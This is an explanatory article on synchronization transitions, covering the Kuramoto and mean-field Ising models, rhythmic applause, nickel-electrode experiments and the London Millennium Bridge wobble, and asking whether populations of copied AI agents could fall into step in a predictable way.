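# Synchronization transitions in coupled oscillators and in populations of similar AI agents

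## What a synchronization transition is and why it is asked about AI agents

Synchronization occurs when repeating processes influence one another and come to repeat together. Metronomes on a loose board settle into a common beat, some species of firefly flash in unison, and a theatre audience can slide from ragged clapping into a single rhythm. In a large population, members often influence one another but keep their own time until coupling, diversity, noise or group size crosses a threshold and a lasting common rhythm appears. This change from disorder to collective order is called a synchronization transition. Its best-known mathematical model is the Kuramoto model, which dates from 1975 and is named after the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto.

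A similar question now arises about software. A few AI models run as many copies, which often read the same data and sometimes one another's output. If these copies can synchronize, it matters whether anyone could calculate in advance the point at which they would.

### Keeping time alone and together

An oscillator is anything that repeats a cycle. Its phase θ is its position in that cycle, written as an angle. If someone claps twice a second and their hands meet at 0 degrees, their phase is 180 degrees a quarter of a second later. The natural frequency ω is how fast an oscillator would run if nothing influenced it, such as the tempo of a person clapping alone. Coupling strength K is how strongly one unit's state changes another's. In a concert hall, it is how much people speed up or slow down their clapping when they hear the others. Diversity is how much the units differ before they interact,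 such as the spread of natural tempos across the audience. Noise is each person's own unsteadiness, independent of everyone else's.

Two people clapping are enough to show how coupling draws units together while diversity drives them apart. In the teaching script *The Kuramoto Model*, the gap x between two phases changes at the rate δω − K sin x, where δω is the difference between the two natural frequencies. The first term widens the gap and the second, which represents the coupling, narrows it. Since the sine never exceeds 1, the coupling can't cancel the first term if K is smaller than δω, and the faster clapper keeps lapping the slower one. Suppose one person claps 2.0 times a second and the other 2.2 times. Without coupling, they drift apart by a fifth of a cycle, or 72 degrees, every second, so the coupling must be able to close more than 72 degrees a second. If it can close 144, the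 gap settles at 30 degrees, and both clap at the average tempo with the naturally faster one slightly ahead. If their natural tempos are exactly the same, any coupling, however weak, brings them together.

Large populations behave in much the same way. *Synchronization in complex networks* (2008) states the general result that units cannot synchronize when their natural frequencies are too diverse for the coupling. The Kuramoto model has a formula for the critical coupling, K_c. Above K_c, one group locks together while the units with the most extreme frequencies keep drifting.

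A population can therefore synchronize when its diversity falls as well as when its coupling rises, and this seems to happen in applause. In *Physics of the rhythmic applause*, Néda, Ravasz and colleagues (2000) had 73 high-school students clap alone, first as they would right after a good performance and then as they would in synchronized clapping. The second time, they clapped about half as fast, and the spread of their tempos was about 2.5 times smaller. In the Kuramoto model the critical coupling is proportional to that spread, so an audience that slows down brings the threshold below its existing coupling. Slow clapping is also quieter, so enthusiastic spectators speed up again, which widens the spread and ends the synchrony. Néda's group did not measure how strongly spectators respond to one another, so their account explains why the rhythm comes and goes but cannot predict when.

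### Measuring order with one number

An order parameter is one number for how far a population is in step. Phases need some care here, because a circle has no beginning. The plain average of 350 degrees and 20 degrees is 185, which points away from both; the true middle is 5 degrees. The remedy is to draw each phase as an arrow of length 1 and to average the arrows. In practice one averages the cosines of the phases to get C and the sines to get S. The length of the average arrow is then

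r = √(C² + S²),

which runs from 0 to 1.

Four clappers at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees have cosines of 1, 0, −1 and 0 and sines of 0, 1, 0 and −1. Both lists average to zero, so r = 0. Three clappers at 0, 30 and 60 degrees have cosines of 1, 0.866 and 0.5, which average 0.789, and sines of 0, 0.5 and 0.866, which average 0.455. The squares of those averages add up to 0.829, and the square root of that sum gives r = 0.91, so these three are close to being in step.

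A population can have structure even when r is near zero. For example, r is exactly 0 when two equal groups clap half a cycle apart. Small populations also show some order by chance. If N phases are drawn at random, r is typically about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for a hundred units and 0.01 for ten thousand.

Many things that might move together have no cycle. One example is an AI agent deciding whether to sell a share or which of two answers to give. For yes/no choices, the corresponding order parameter is the average m, with each yes counted as +1 and each no as −1. Fifty yes and fifty no give m = 0, eighty-three yes and seventeen no give m = 0.66, and a unanimous no gives m = −1. A population that agrees on a choice has reached consensus and has no shared rhythm, but the mathematics of consensus and synchronization is similar enough that the same terms can describe both.

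### Why there is a threshold

A phase transition is a change of a whole system from one kind of behaviour to another, as when water freezes or cooling iron becomes a magnet. Kadanoff (2009) distinguishes two kinds in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*. In a first-order transition the order parameter jumps, while in a continuous one it grows from zero without a jump, and the point where it starts to grow is called a critical point. The difference matters in practice because first-order transitions often show hysteresis, or dependence on history, meaning that order appears at one coupling strength and disappears only at a lower one.

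The simplest model with a critical point is the Ising model of a magnet, in which every unit takes the value +1 or −1 and tends to agree with its neighbours. Its mean-field version, the one that can be solved on paper, replaces the neighbours by the average state of the population. Each unit then responds to that one average, and m has to satisfy

m = tanh(h + Km).

Here h is an outside influence that acts equally on every unit, and K is the combined influence of all the other units on each one, relative to the noise. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, with a slope of 1 at zero.

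If h = 0 and chance produces a small majority, m = 0.10, what happens next depends on K. With K = 0.8, the units respond with an average of 0.08, then 0.06, and the majority shrinks towards zero. With K = 1.2, they respond with about 0.12, then 0.14, and the majority keeps growing until the flattening of the curve stops it at 0.66. The threshold is K = 1, where a small majority produces a response of about the same size. The equation is symmetric between yes and no, so the direction of the final majority depends on which side chance favoured at the start.

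Kadanoff shows that a perfectly sharp transition exists only in an infinite system. Real populations are finite, so the change is smooth, but it becomes steeper as units are added, until a casual observer would call it sudden. The mean-field shortcut can also be wrong. It predicts order for units in a line, each influenced only by its two neighbours, but no order exists there because a single break anywhere in the chain cuts one end off from the other. Whether a population becomes ordered therefore depends on who influences whom as well as how strongly.

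### Universality and prediction

Physicists have found that near a transition most details of the individual units stop affecting the onset, so predicting it may not require simulating the whole population. They call this universality. *Idealizations and analogies* (2021) defines a property as universal if systems behave alike around their own transitions even though their constituents and transition temperatures are completely different. For example, the mean-field magnet and the Kuramoto model follow the same square-root law near their thresholds, although yes/no choices have little in common with rotating phases. In the magnet, m grows as the square root of the distance from the threshold just above K = 1. It is about 0.17 at K = 1.01 and about 0.33 at K = 1.04, so four times the distance gives roughly twice the order. The Kuramoto order parameter r grows in the same way just above its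 own threshold.

Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, give a reason why so few numbers suffice. They took an Ising model with thirteen adjustable parameters and calculated how much each combination of parameters affects what an observer sees. When the observer tracks every unit, no small set of combinations dominates. As the observer samples the units more sparsely, nearly all the combinations matter less and less, except for the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of the external field. Their other example is diffusion in water, where a measurement reveals nothing about the bond angle of the water molecule and the prediction doesn't require it.

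The question is asked about AI agents in the hope that a few measured quantities, such as the average response to others and the spread among units, might determine the behaviour of a population whose members nobody could model one by one. Universality describes how order grows once it starts, but the point where it starts has to be measured in the particular system or calculated from that system's coupling and diversity. *Quantum phase transitions* points out that iron and nickel have the same critical exponents, the numbers that describe the shape of the onset, but very different critical temperatures. Machta and colleagues add that outside physics there is often no clean separation between the scale of the parts and the scale of the whole, and that without it there is no systematic way to simplify a model, even where a few combinations of parameters dominate.

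### Three ways to act alike

A population can move together through mutual coupling, in which its members influence one another, as in the clapping audience. It can also do so because of shared input, a signal that reaches all units alike. Street lamps with light sensors come on within minutes of each other at dusk, though no lamp affects any other. A third cause is shared bias, a preference that the units hold before they see one another's choices. If you ask a hundred people separately for a number between one and ten, surprisingly many will pick seven.

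Only mutual coupling can produce a synchronization transition in the strict sense, because the threshold comes from feedback that makes a small majority larger. In the equation for m, shared input and shared bias both belong in h. If K is zero, m rises smoothly as h increases from zero, with no critical value. A sudden change is not enough to show that a transition occurred. Lamps with nearly the same sensor setting come on almost at once because the light is falling and their settings are similar.

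These mechanisms are indistinguishable in a snapshot. A population with coupling K = 1.2 and no outside lean can settle at m = 0.66, and a population with no coupling and a lean of h = 0.79 also has m = 0.66. An observer who counts 83 yes and 17 no cannot tell which population it is. The economist Charles Manski calls the general difficulty the reflection problem. In his lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski 2006), he compares it to watching a person and a mirror image move at the same time without knowing any optics. More watching does not reveal whether the image causes the person's movement, the image follows it, or both respond to something else. Manski argues that observations of group behaviour have to be combined with strong enough assumptions about how individuals behave and interact. An experimenter can supply some of that knowledge by cutting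 the channel between the units and seeing whether the agreement survives.

The mechanisms can also act together. A lean of h = 0.1 by itself moves a population from an even split to about 55 against 45. Adding a coupling of K = 0.9, which is below the threshold, makes the split about 75 against 25. Coupling too weak to create a majority can still enlarge one that a shared bias started. A signal that looks like shared input is really a channel for coupling if the population's actions change it. A market price reaches every trader alike, but the traders' own orders move it, and the sway of a footbridge likewise depends on the people walking across. Dusk, in contrast, does not depend on the lamps.

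### The question about AI agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a text description of a situation and chooses the next action. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes how an institution may run hundreds of coding assistants on one foundation model (a general model that many products build on), or a fleet of triage assistants on one clinical model. If these agents tend to fail together rather than independently, their combined failures could exceed what the institution can tolerate, even though each agent looks acceptable alone. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) raises a related worry about trading agents in a shared information environment.

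The vocabulary of oscillators carries over fairly easily. Coupling is how far an agent's choice shifts when the agent reads others' choices, or a price or queue that those choices have altered. Diversity comes from differences in the underlying models, instructions, tools and past records. Noise comes largely from random sampling, in which a language model draws each word from a set of likely ones. Copies of one model with the same instructions have very little diversity. Identical oscillators lock under any coupling, however weak, so noise has to be the main thing that keeps such a population from synchronizing.

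It is much less clear whether the theory carries over to AI agents. An agent's response to the crowd may depend on how the prompt words the crowd's behaviour, in which case no single coupling strength K describes that response. Some agents may do the opposite of what most others do. Shared bias should also be strongest among copies of one model, so agreement among them is weak evidence of coupling.

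A convincing yes would require calculating the threshold from measured coupling and diversity, then observing it. An experimenter would first test agents one at a time, recording what each chooses when it knows nothing of the others, how much the agents differ, and how far a choice shifts as the reported majority grows. The experimenter would compute a critical value from these measurements, then let the population interact at settings on both sides of it. Order appearing near the computed value but not well below it would confirm the prediction. Running the full population and fitting a curve afterwards would show only that a transition exists, which is a weaker result. If the agents agreed just as well without communicating, there would be no synchronization transition to predict.

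## The Kuramoto model

The Kuramoto model describes a large population of oscillators in which every unit influences every other. *The Kuramoto model in complex networks* (Rodrigues, Peron and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea to Norbert Wiener, who suspected that the brain's alpha rhythm and the flashing of fireflies had the same explanation. In the 1960s Arthur Winfree simulated populations of oscillators and found that they synchronized only when the coupling outweighed the spread of their frequencies. His equations were too hard to solve in general. Kuramoto kept the spread and the mutual influence but made the influence a sine function, which allowed him to calculate the synchronization threshold on paper.

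### The equation and its mean field

In a population of N oscillators, the phase of oscillator i changes at the rate

dθ_i/dt = ω_i + (K/N) Σ sin(θ_j − θ_i),

where the sum runs over all oscillators j. The first term is the oscillator's natural frequency. In the second, the sine is positive when oscillator j is less than half a cycle ahead, so oscillator i speeds up, and negative when j is behind, so oscillator i slows down. Dividing by N keeps the total influence on each oscillator from growing with the size of the population.

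The sum looks as if each oscillator had to keep track of all the others, but it depends only on their average. If the average arrow of the population has length r and points at the angle ψ, the equation becomes

dθ_i/dt = ω_i + K r sin(ψ − θ_i).

The three clappers at 0, 30 and 60 degrees had r = 0.91, and their average arrow points at 30 degrees. For the clapper at 0 degrees, the sines of the three gaps are 0, 0.5 and 0.866, which average 0.455. The short form also gives 0.455, which is 0.91 times the sine of 30 degrees. Replacing the other oscillators by their average is exact here because every oscillator responds to all the others equally, whereas for the magnet it was an approximation.

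The short form also shows the source of the feedback. The pull on each oscillator is K times r, so, as Rodrigues and colleagues point out, a small increase in order strengthens the pull, which synchronizes more oscillators. As in the magnet, the coupling determines whether order grows or dies out, but here it must overcome the spread of natural frequencies instead of noise.

### Calculating the threshold

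Kuramoto assumed some amount of order r, worked out how the oscillators respond to it, and checked whether their response produces the same r. If every frequency is measured relative to the average, the common rhythm stays at angle zero, and an oscillator at angle θ with relative frequency ω moves at the rate ω − K r sin θ. This is the equation for the gap between two clappers, with Kr in place of K, so the oscillators divide into two groups in the same way.

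If ω is between −Kr and Kr, the oscillator locks, settling at the angle where sin θ = ω/(Kr). This puts it ahead of the common rhythm if it is naturally fast and behind if it is slow. Its contribution to the order is the cosine of that angle, which is 1 for an oscillator at the average frequency and falls to 0 for one that only just locks. Oscillators outside this frequency range drift, repeatedly overtaking the common rhythm or falling behind it. If the spread of frequencies is symmetric, they add nothing to the order, because each fast drifter's contribution is cancelled by that of an equally slow one.

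All the order therefore comes from the locked group. Let g(ω) be the density of natural frequencies, meaning the share of the population per unit of frequency. Adding up the cosines gives the self-consistency condition

r = ∫ √(1 − ω²/(Kr)²) g(ω) dω, with ω running from −Kr to Kr.

This always has the solution r = 0, complete disorder. To see when another solution appears, suppose r is very small. The window is then so narrow that the density hardly varies across it and is close to g(0), its value at the centre. The window has a width of 2Kr, so it holds a share 2Kr g(0) of the population, and the average cosine inside it is π/4. The order they produce is the product of the two, (π/2) K g(0) r. If the factor in front of r is below 1, a small amount of order produces less than itself and fades. If the factor is above 1, order grows. The two cases meet at

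K_c = 2/(π g(0)).

The threshold K_c depends on the density of natural frequencies at the centre of their distribution. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, K_c is about 1.6σ. A few units that run much faster or slower than the rest will drift, but they barely affect the coupling at which the others begin to lock.

What stops the growth above K_c is that the window widens as r increases and takes in frequencies that fewer oscillators have. Near a rounded peak the density falls off as the square of the distance from the centre, so the loss grows as r². The gain from extra coupling grows in proportion to K − K_c. Setting one against the other gives

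r ≈ √(16 (K − K_c) / (π K_c⁴ |g″(0)|)),

where g″(0) measures how sharply the peak curves. This is the square-root law that the Kuramoto model shares with the mean-field magnet.

The integral has an exact solution when the natural frequencies follow a Lorentzian distribution, g(ω) = (γ/π)/(γ² + ω²). This is a bell-like curve with long tails, and its half-width γ is the distance from the centre at which the density falls to half its peak. The density at the centre is 1/(πγ), so the threshold is K_c = 2γ, and above it r = √(1 − K_c/K). For example, γ = 0.5 gives K_c = 1.

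| Coupling K | Order r | Share of oscillators that lock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | none |
| 1.01 | 0.10 | 13% |
| 1.1 | 0.30 | 37% |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 78% |
| 4 | 0.87 | 91% |

The onset of synchronization is continuous but steep. More than a third of the oscillators lock when the coupling is 10% above the threshold, but even when it is four times the threshold, a tenth still drift.

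Kuramoto's argument shows that a partly synchronized state can exist above K_c, but it does not show that a population would reach that state, or that the population would stay disordered below K_c. Strogatz and Mirollo (1991), in *Stability of incoherence in a population of coupled oscillators*, proved that disorder becomes unstable exactly at K_c. The stability of the synchronized state took longer to prove, and *The Kuramoto Model* still listed it as an open problem in 2005. Hayato Chiba published a proof in 2015 for normal and Lorentzian distributions of natural frequencies.

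The stability calculation also gives the rate at which a small amount of order grows or fades, which is K/2 − γ for a Lorentzian spread. With γ = 0.5, chance order halves in about 7 units of time at K = 0.8 but takes about 69 at K = 0.98. A population that recovers increasingly slowly from small disturbances is therefore approaching its threshold, and an observer could notice this slowing before any lasting order appears.

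### Identical copies and noise

As the distribution of natural frequencies narrows, its central density rises and K_c falls towards zero, so identical oscillators without noise synchronize under any coupling, however weak. Mathematicians have since replaced the sine with other interactions to find which ones bring identical units to a single point from almost any starting arrangement. One of these interactions comes from a stylized model of the transformer, the architecture behind language models. In that model, the points on the circle represent pieces of text inside a single network, so its results do not apply directly to a population of separate agents.

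Noise restores the threshold. Suppose each oscillator receives small random pushes, independent of everyone else's, so that after a time t its phase has typically strayed by √(2Dt) from where it would have been. The number D is the noise strength. In *The Kuramoto Model*, identical oscillators with this noise have

K_c = 2D,

and oscillators with a Lorentzian spread as well have K_c = 2γ + 2D. Randomness can therefore do the work of diversity. A population with γ = 0.5 and no noise has the same threshold, K_c = 1, as a population of identical copies with D = 0.5.

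The two are not interchangeable in every respect. At K = 2 the diverse population has r = 0.71, while solving the corresponding condition for the noisy copies gives r = 0.83. Diversity leaves the same outliers permanently out of step, but with noise every copy strays now and then and comes back. The simple sum also holds only for the Lorentzian. In general,

K_c = 2 / ∫ [D/(D² + ω²)] g(ω) dω,

and for a flat spread between −0.5 and 0.5 with D = 0.5 this gives 1.27. The spread alone would require 0.64 and the noise alone 1.00, so together they raise the threshold by less than the sum of their separate effects.

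If something like the Kuramoto model describes copies of one language model, then making their sampling less random lowers the coupling strength needed for them to synchronize.

In some systems, however, noise or diversity can promote synchronization. In *Noise enhanced phase synchronization and coherence resonance in sets of chaotic oscillators*, Kiss, Zhai and colleagues (2003) found that noise could help two weakly coupled chaotic oscillators synchronize below their threshold. *Frequency synchronization induced by frequency detuning* describes an experiment in which 80 oscillating nickel electrodes, in two groups of 40, synchronized when their frequencies were made to differ. The first system differs from the plain Kuramoto model in having chaotic oscillators, and the second in having modular coupling. The rule that more variety means a higher threshold therefore needs checking for each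 new kind of unit.

### When the onset is gradual and when it is abrupt

The square-root law holds when every unit is coupled to every other through a sine function and the distribution of natural frequencies is symmetric with one rounded peak. In these cases, the peak's height determines the threshold and its curvature determines how steeply r rises, but the exponent is always one half. Changing an assumption of the derivation can change the exponent or make the onset abrupt instead of gradual.

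The simplest case is a uniform distribution of natural frequencies between −γ and γ. Widening the locking window normally brings in frequencies that fewer oscillators have, which limits r. Here the density is constant, so nothing limits r until the window reaches the edges. Pazó calculates in *Thermodynamic limit of the first-order phase transition in the Kuramoto model* that at K_c = 4γ/π, r jumps from 0 to π/4, about 0.79, and all the oscillators lock at once. Just above K_c, r − π/4 grows as (K − K_c)^(2/3). When the coupling is lowered again, the locked state disappears at the same K_c, so the jump has no hysteresis.

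According to *Transition to Collective Oscillations in Finite Kuramoto Ensembles* (2017), the only symmetric single-peaked spreads that produce a jump are those with a flat top. The top need not cover the whole spread. Pazó also considers a hat shape, in which the density is twice as high over the middle half as over the outer parts. By the argument above, r should jump to about 0.52 at K = 0.95γ, and the outer oscillators should then join gradually until the last ones lock at K = 1.19γ. Any rounding of the top removes the jump in principle, though a nearly flat peak still gives a very steep rise.

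If a population mixes two types of unit, its distribution of natural frequencies may have two peaks with a dip between them. The curvature at the centre is then positive, and the synchronized solution first extends below K_c, so synchronization can begin abruptly. The formula for K_c can also fail, because each type may form its own rhythm before the two merge. *The Kuramoto Model* identifies this case by complex growth rates, which mean that the order parameter pulsates.

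How r grows above the threshold also depends on the shape of the interaction. A sine completes one cycle as the gap x between two phases goes once round the circle. For many real oscillators, the interaction has an additional term, such as sin 2x, that completes two cycles and is called a second harmonic. *Dynamical Order and Complexity in Populations of Electrochemical Oscillators* (Kiss, Zhai and Hudson, 2005) compares the square-root law with a result that Hiroaki Daido published in 1996 for such interactions, in which r grows in direct proportion to K − K_c. Quadrupling the distance from the threshold then quadruples r instead of doubling it. Oscillators with inertia, such as the generators of an electric grid, need a further term in the equation and can behave differently again.

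Jumps with strong hysteresis can arise when oscillators influence only those they are linked to. Rodrigues and colleagues note that until 2011 researchers had reported only gradual onsets in networks of Kuramoto oscillators. In *Explosive Synchronization Transitions in Scale-free Networks* (2011), Gómez-Gardeñes, Gómez and colleagues set each oscillator's natural frequency equal to its number of links. They simulated 1,000 oscillators with an average of six links each, raised the coupling in steps of 0.02, then lowered it the same way. In networks where most oscillators had similar numbers of links, r rose gradually and fell back along the same curve. In a scale-free network, where most oscillators have few links and a few hubs have very many, r stayed near 0 as the coupling rose, then jumped to nearly 1. As the coupling fell, r stayed high until the coupling was clearly below the value at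 which r had jumped.

To find the cause, they kept the same networks and set of frequencies but assigned the frequencies to units at random, and the onset became gradual. The coupling, the spread of frequencies and the distribution of links were not enough to tell the two cases apart without knowing which frequencies belonged to the hubs. Watching individual units would not have helped much either, because in the abrupt case the units kept their natural frequencies until almost the whole network locked.

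A star, with one hub linked to n outer units that have no other links, is simple enough to solve. The hub has natural frequency n and each outer unit has natural frequency 1, so the average is 2n/(n + 1). To rotate at this average, an outer unit has to gain (n − 1)/(n + 1) through its single link, which requires a coupling per link at least that large. For n = 10, synchrony breaks down when the coupling is lowered to 0.82, where r is still 10/11, or 0.91. Simulations by Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues matched both numbers. If the star starts out disordered and the coupling is raised, it stays disordered past 0.82, and the gap between the two thresholds widens as n grows.

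The effect also occurs outside models of sine-coupled phases. In *Explosive synchronization in networks of Type-I neurons with electrical synapses* (2025), 1,000 model neurons on scale-free networks synchronized abruptly, with hysteresis, when a neuron's drive rose with its number of links. The hysteresis shrank as that dependence became steeper and almost vanished at the steepest setting.

### Small populations

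All these thresholds assume an infinite population. In a finite one, the chance order of about 1/√N never disappears, and the population amplifies it near the threshold. *The Kuramoto Model* gives Daido's result that, below K_c, the fluctuations in r grow as 1/√((K_c − K)N). They become about three times larger when K is ten times closer to K_c, so chance order is hard to distinguish from lasting order in a small population.

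Estimating the threshold from a small sample is also difficult. Suppose we measure the natural frequencies of 50 oscillators from the Lorentzian population with γ = 0.5, and estimate g(0) by counting those within 0.25 of the centre. The expected count is about 15, but 12 or 18 would not be unusual. A count of 12 gives an estimated K_c of 1.3 and a count of 18 gives 0.9, when the true value is 1. A forecast for a few dozen units should therefore be a range, even if the model is exactly right.

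The jump for a flat spread of frequencies also looks different in a finite population. Pazó found that as the coupling falls, the locked group breaks up through a series of splits, which crowd together at K_c as N grows. The coupling at which the first split occurs depends on the choice of frequencies. If they are evenly spaced and include both ends of the range, the first split occurs about K_c/N above K_c, which is 1% for a hundred oscillators. If each frequency is at the middle of its own equal slice of the range, the first split is closer to K_c, and its distance from K_c shrinks roughly as N^(−1.5).

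### A laboratory test with 64 electrodes

In 2002 István Kiss, Yumei Zhai and John Hudson published a test of the theory on chemical oscillators in *Science*. Their 2005 lecture describes the set-up. They placed 64 nickel electrodes in sulfuric acid and held them at a constant voltage. Under suitable conditions the nickel dissolves in a steady rhythm, because a fast process speeds up the reaction and a slower one at the metal's surface holds it back. The current through each electrode shows where it is in its cycle. No two electrodes are exactly alike, so their natural frequencies differ slightly.

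The experimenters controlled the coupling with resistors, one for each electrode and one shared by all. When one electrode draws more current, the voltage across the shared resistor changes, which affects all the others equally, much as the mean field does in the equation. The experimenters raised the coupling by moving resistance from the individual resistors to the shared one. They kept the total constant so that the conditions for a single electrode did not change. The coupling strength K was the ratio of the shared resistance to the combined resistance of the individual resistors. Its value depends on this definition, so it is not directly comparable with the K of the worked example.

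Without added coupling, the electrodes' order parameter r was at the chance level for a finite population, which is about 0.125 for 64 units. The experimenters compared the electrodes' frequencies at K = 0, K = 0.034 and K = 0.15, and measured r over a range of couplings. For electrodes with a smooth, nearly sine-shaped rhythm, r stayed near its chance level up to a threshold and then rose with an exponent of 0.56, compared with the 0.5 predicted by Kuramoto's theory. At a higher resistance, the rhythm became mildly relaxational, meaning that slow build-ups alternated with quick releases, and the interaction acquired higher harmonics. The exponent rose to 0.89, close to the value of 1 predicted by Daido's theory.

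This is good evidence that the theory describes real oscillators, including how the type of interaction changes the onset. With 64 units the threshold is blurred, and the exponent depends on where the threshold is placed, so a difference of 0.06 or 0.11 from theory is not surprising. But the exponent describes the shape of the onset, so agreement on the exponent does not test a calculation of where the onset occurs.

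Kiss and colleagues came closer to prediction by measuring single electrodes. They disturbed one electrode at different points in its cycle, recorded how far its phase shifted each time, and used these measurements to calculate how two electrodes should influence each other. For smooth electrodes, the measured curve implied that the population could settle only into a single synchronized group. For more strongly relaxational electrodes, it allowed several groups, which the experiments produced. At K = 1.5, moderately relaxational electrodes could either form one group or split into groups of 52 and 12, and a disturbance could move them from one arrangement to the other. Researchers can also measure response curves for language models, though these may not resemble a sine.

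## The London Millennium Bridge

People on a footbridge can influence one another through the deck, as Kiss's electrodes did through a shared resistor, because each person pushes the deck sideways and feels it move. The Millennium Bridge is a slender suspension footbridge across the Thames in London, 333 metres long in three spans. It opened on 10 June 2000, and up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, with as many as 2,000 on it at a time. According to *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two engineers from Arup, which engineered the bridge, large groups made the deck sway from side to side. The sway died down when the crowd thinned or stopped walking. It was also self-limiting, because people held on to the balustrades when they could no longer walk properly. The bridge closed on 12 June.

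Someone who takes two steps a second pushes the deck left on one step and right on the next, so the sideways push has a frequency of about 1 Hz. It is roughly a tenth as strong as the downward push. Before 2000, designers gave sideways forces little attention because they assumed that the pushes of people walking out of step would largely cancel.

### The crowd tests

Arup returned to the bridge that summer with volunteers and accelerometers. The best-known test used the north span, whose slowest sideways vibration has a frequency of 1.03 Hz. According to Newland's *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*, the organisers asked people to walk at the speed that matched this vibration and added more walkers in steps. The sway grew only slightly until 166 people were walking on the span, which holds perhaps 700 when full. The sway then increased so violently that the organisers stopped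 the test.

The engineers also worked out how hard the walkers were pushing. When a constant crowd keeps the deck swaying steadily, the walkers must supply as much energy as damping removes. From this balance, the engineers found that the average force per person in the direction of the deck's motion was proportional to the deck's sideways velocity, F = kV, with k around 300 newtons per metre per second. At 0.1 metres per second, each walker pushes with about 30 newtons.

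The critical crowd follows from setting the walkers' push against the damping. Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, published the engineers' analysis, and Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, give its formula as

N = 4πζfM / (μk).

Here f is the frequency of the vibration and M is the mass that takes part in it. The damping ratio ζ is the damping that makes the sway die out, as a fraction of the damping that would stop the deck from swinging at all. The numerator is the damping force at a velocity of 1 metre per second, and the denominator is the average walker's push at the same velocity. The factor μ is 0.5 because people near the ends of a span stand where the deck moves less.

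For the north span, f = 1.03 Hz, M = 113,000 kg and ζ is usually taken as 0.0075, so the formula gives a critical crowd of 73. In the test, it took 166 people to produce the sway. Part of the discrepancy may come from the damping ratio, which is hard to know exactly. Some later simulations used 0.02, which gives 195. Low and Burnton also report that the sway did not always start as soon as the crowd passed the critical number. It sometimes seemed to need a trigger such as wind. The formula gives the crowd size at which sway can grow, so a test may reach a larger crowd before the sway starts.

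### The 2005 model of a crowd falling into step

The engineers' formula uses a measured value of k and does not explain why people push with the motion. The Ingenia article attributes this to synchronization. Some footsteps coincide by chance and move the deck slightly, people find it more comfortable to walk in time with the movement, and their pushes then reinforce it. In 2005 Steven Strogatz and colleagues turned this account into a model.

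The deck is a damped oscillator with sideways displacement X:

M X″ + B X′ + M Ω₀² X = G Σ sin θ_i.

The damping coefficient B is about 11,000, the numerator of the engineers' formula, and Ω₀ is the deck's natural frequency in radians per second. Each walker pushes with a maximum force G of about 30 newtons, and θ_i is the walker's phase. The walkers obey

dθ_i/dt = ω_i + C A sin(Ψ − θ_i + α),

where A and Ψ are the amplitude and phase of the sway and C measures how readily people adjust their steps to it. The angle α is a quarter of a cycle, which draws each walker towards pushing exactly with the deck's velocity. There is no term for one walker's influence on another, since all the coupling goes through A.

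If the walkers have order r, their combined push is NGr. A deck driven at its natural frequency settles at an amplitude equal to the push divided by BΩ₀, so A = NGr/(BΩ₀). Putting this into the second equation gives each walker a pull of K r, with

K = NGC / (BΩ₀).

This is the pull in the Kuramoto model, and every additional walker increases the coupling strength K. Setting K equal to the Kuramoto threshold gives the critical crowd,

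N_c = 2BΩ₀ / (π G C g(Ω₀)),

where g(Ω₀) is the density of natural walking frequencies at the frequency of the deck. With a standard deviation of 0.1 Hz among walkers and C = 16 per metre per second, N_c is just under 150. At this value of C, a sway of 1 centimetre captures only people whose natural frequency is within 0.025 Hz of the deck's, while a sway of 4 centimetres captures everyone within 0.1 Hz.

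Strogatz's group chose the value of C, which nobody had measured, to make the threshold agree with the crowd test, so that agreement was not a prediction. The model's other results depended less on that choice. It gave sways of about 20 millimetres, similar to those in the test, and reproduced the proportionality between push and velocity without assuming it. Its timing was less accurate. Just above the threshold, order should take about 3,200/(N − N_c) seconds to grow by a factor of 2.7, which is 200 seconds for 164 walkers. On the real bridge the sway built up in about a minute, two or three times faster than in the simulation.

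Abdulrehem and Ott (2008), in *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge*, analysed a closely related model in which walkers respond to the deck's acceleration. Using an estimate of the walkers' sensitivity that they trusted only to an order of magnitude, they calculated a critical crowd of 73. They describe this as in the range of the observed value, 166, though it is less than half that number. As in the Kuramoto model, there would be no threshold if the walkers were identical. The threshold rises steeply when the average walking frequency differs from the bridge's frequency. With their values for the Millennium Bridge, a 10% difference multiplies the critical crowd by about 2.6.

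The bridge became the standard example of crowd synchrony for clear reasons. Film from the opening day shows dozens of people rocking from side to side together. The pedestrians were strangers with no leader, the motion began abruptly, and the mathematics reduces to a model that physicists already knew how to solve. *Phase Transitions with Coupled Lasers Array, PhD Research Summary* (2025) still uses the bridge to introduce crowd synchrony, before reporting an experiment in which lasers stayed independent below a critical number and mostly locked above it. The experiment is good evidence that units can synchronize in this way, but it cannot show that the pedestrians did.

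### How people out of step can shake a bridge

Some researchers have doubted that people walking in step caused the wobble. Four days after the opening, the physicist Brian Josephson wrote that the problem "has little to do with crowds walking in step". He attributed it to people's efforts to keep their balance, as when several people stand up in a small boat. In 2008 John Macdonald of the University of Bristol developed a balance-based explanation, and the Royal Society's *Scientist solves first day wobbles for Millennium Bridge* (2008) reported that it cast doubt on the accepted one. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues made the fullest case against synchrony as the cause in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (2021).

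Their argument starts from the mechanics of a single step. While one foot is on the ground, a walker's body behaves like an upside-down pendulum on a stiff leg. The leg leans, so it pushes the deck sideways as well as down, and the sideways push grows with the lean. Suppose two people put a foot down at the same moment in mirror-image positions. One has the foot to the left of the body and pushes the deck left, while the other has the foot to the right and pushes equally hard to the right. On a still deck the two pushes cancel.

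If the deck then moves to the left, it carries both feet with it, but the bodies lag behind because of their inertia. The leg that was pushing left now leans more and pushes harder, and the leg that was pushing right stands more upright and pushes less. Together the two people push the deck in the direction it is already moving. For a person of 77 kg with an effective leg length of 1.17 metres, each centimetre of deck movement changes the push by about 6 newtons. Both people then take a new step, so the change depends on how far the deck has moved since the foot came down, and therefore on the deck's velocity. If the deck moves to the right instead, the same argument gives a push to the right.

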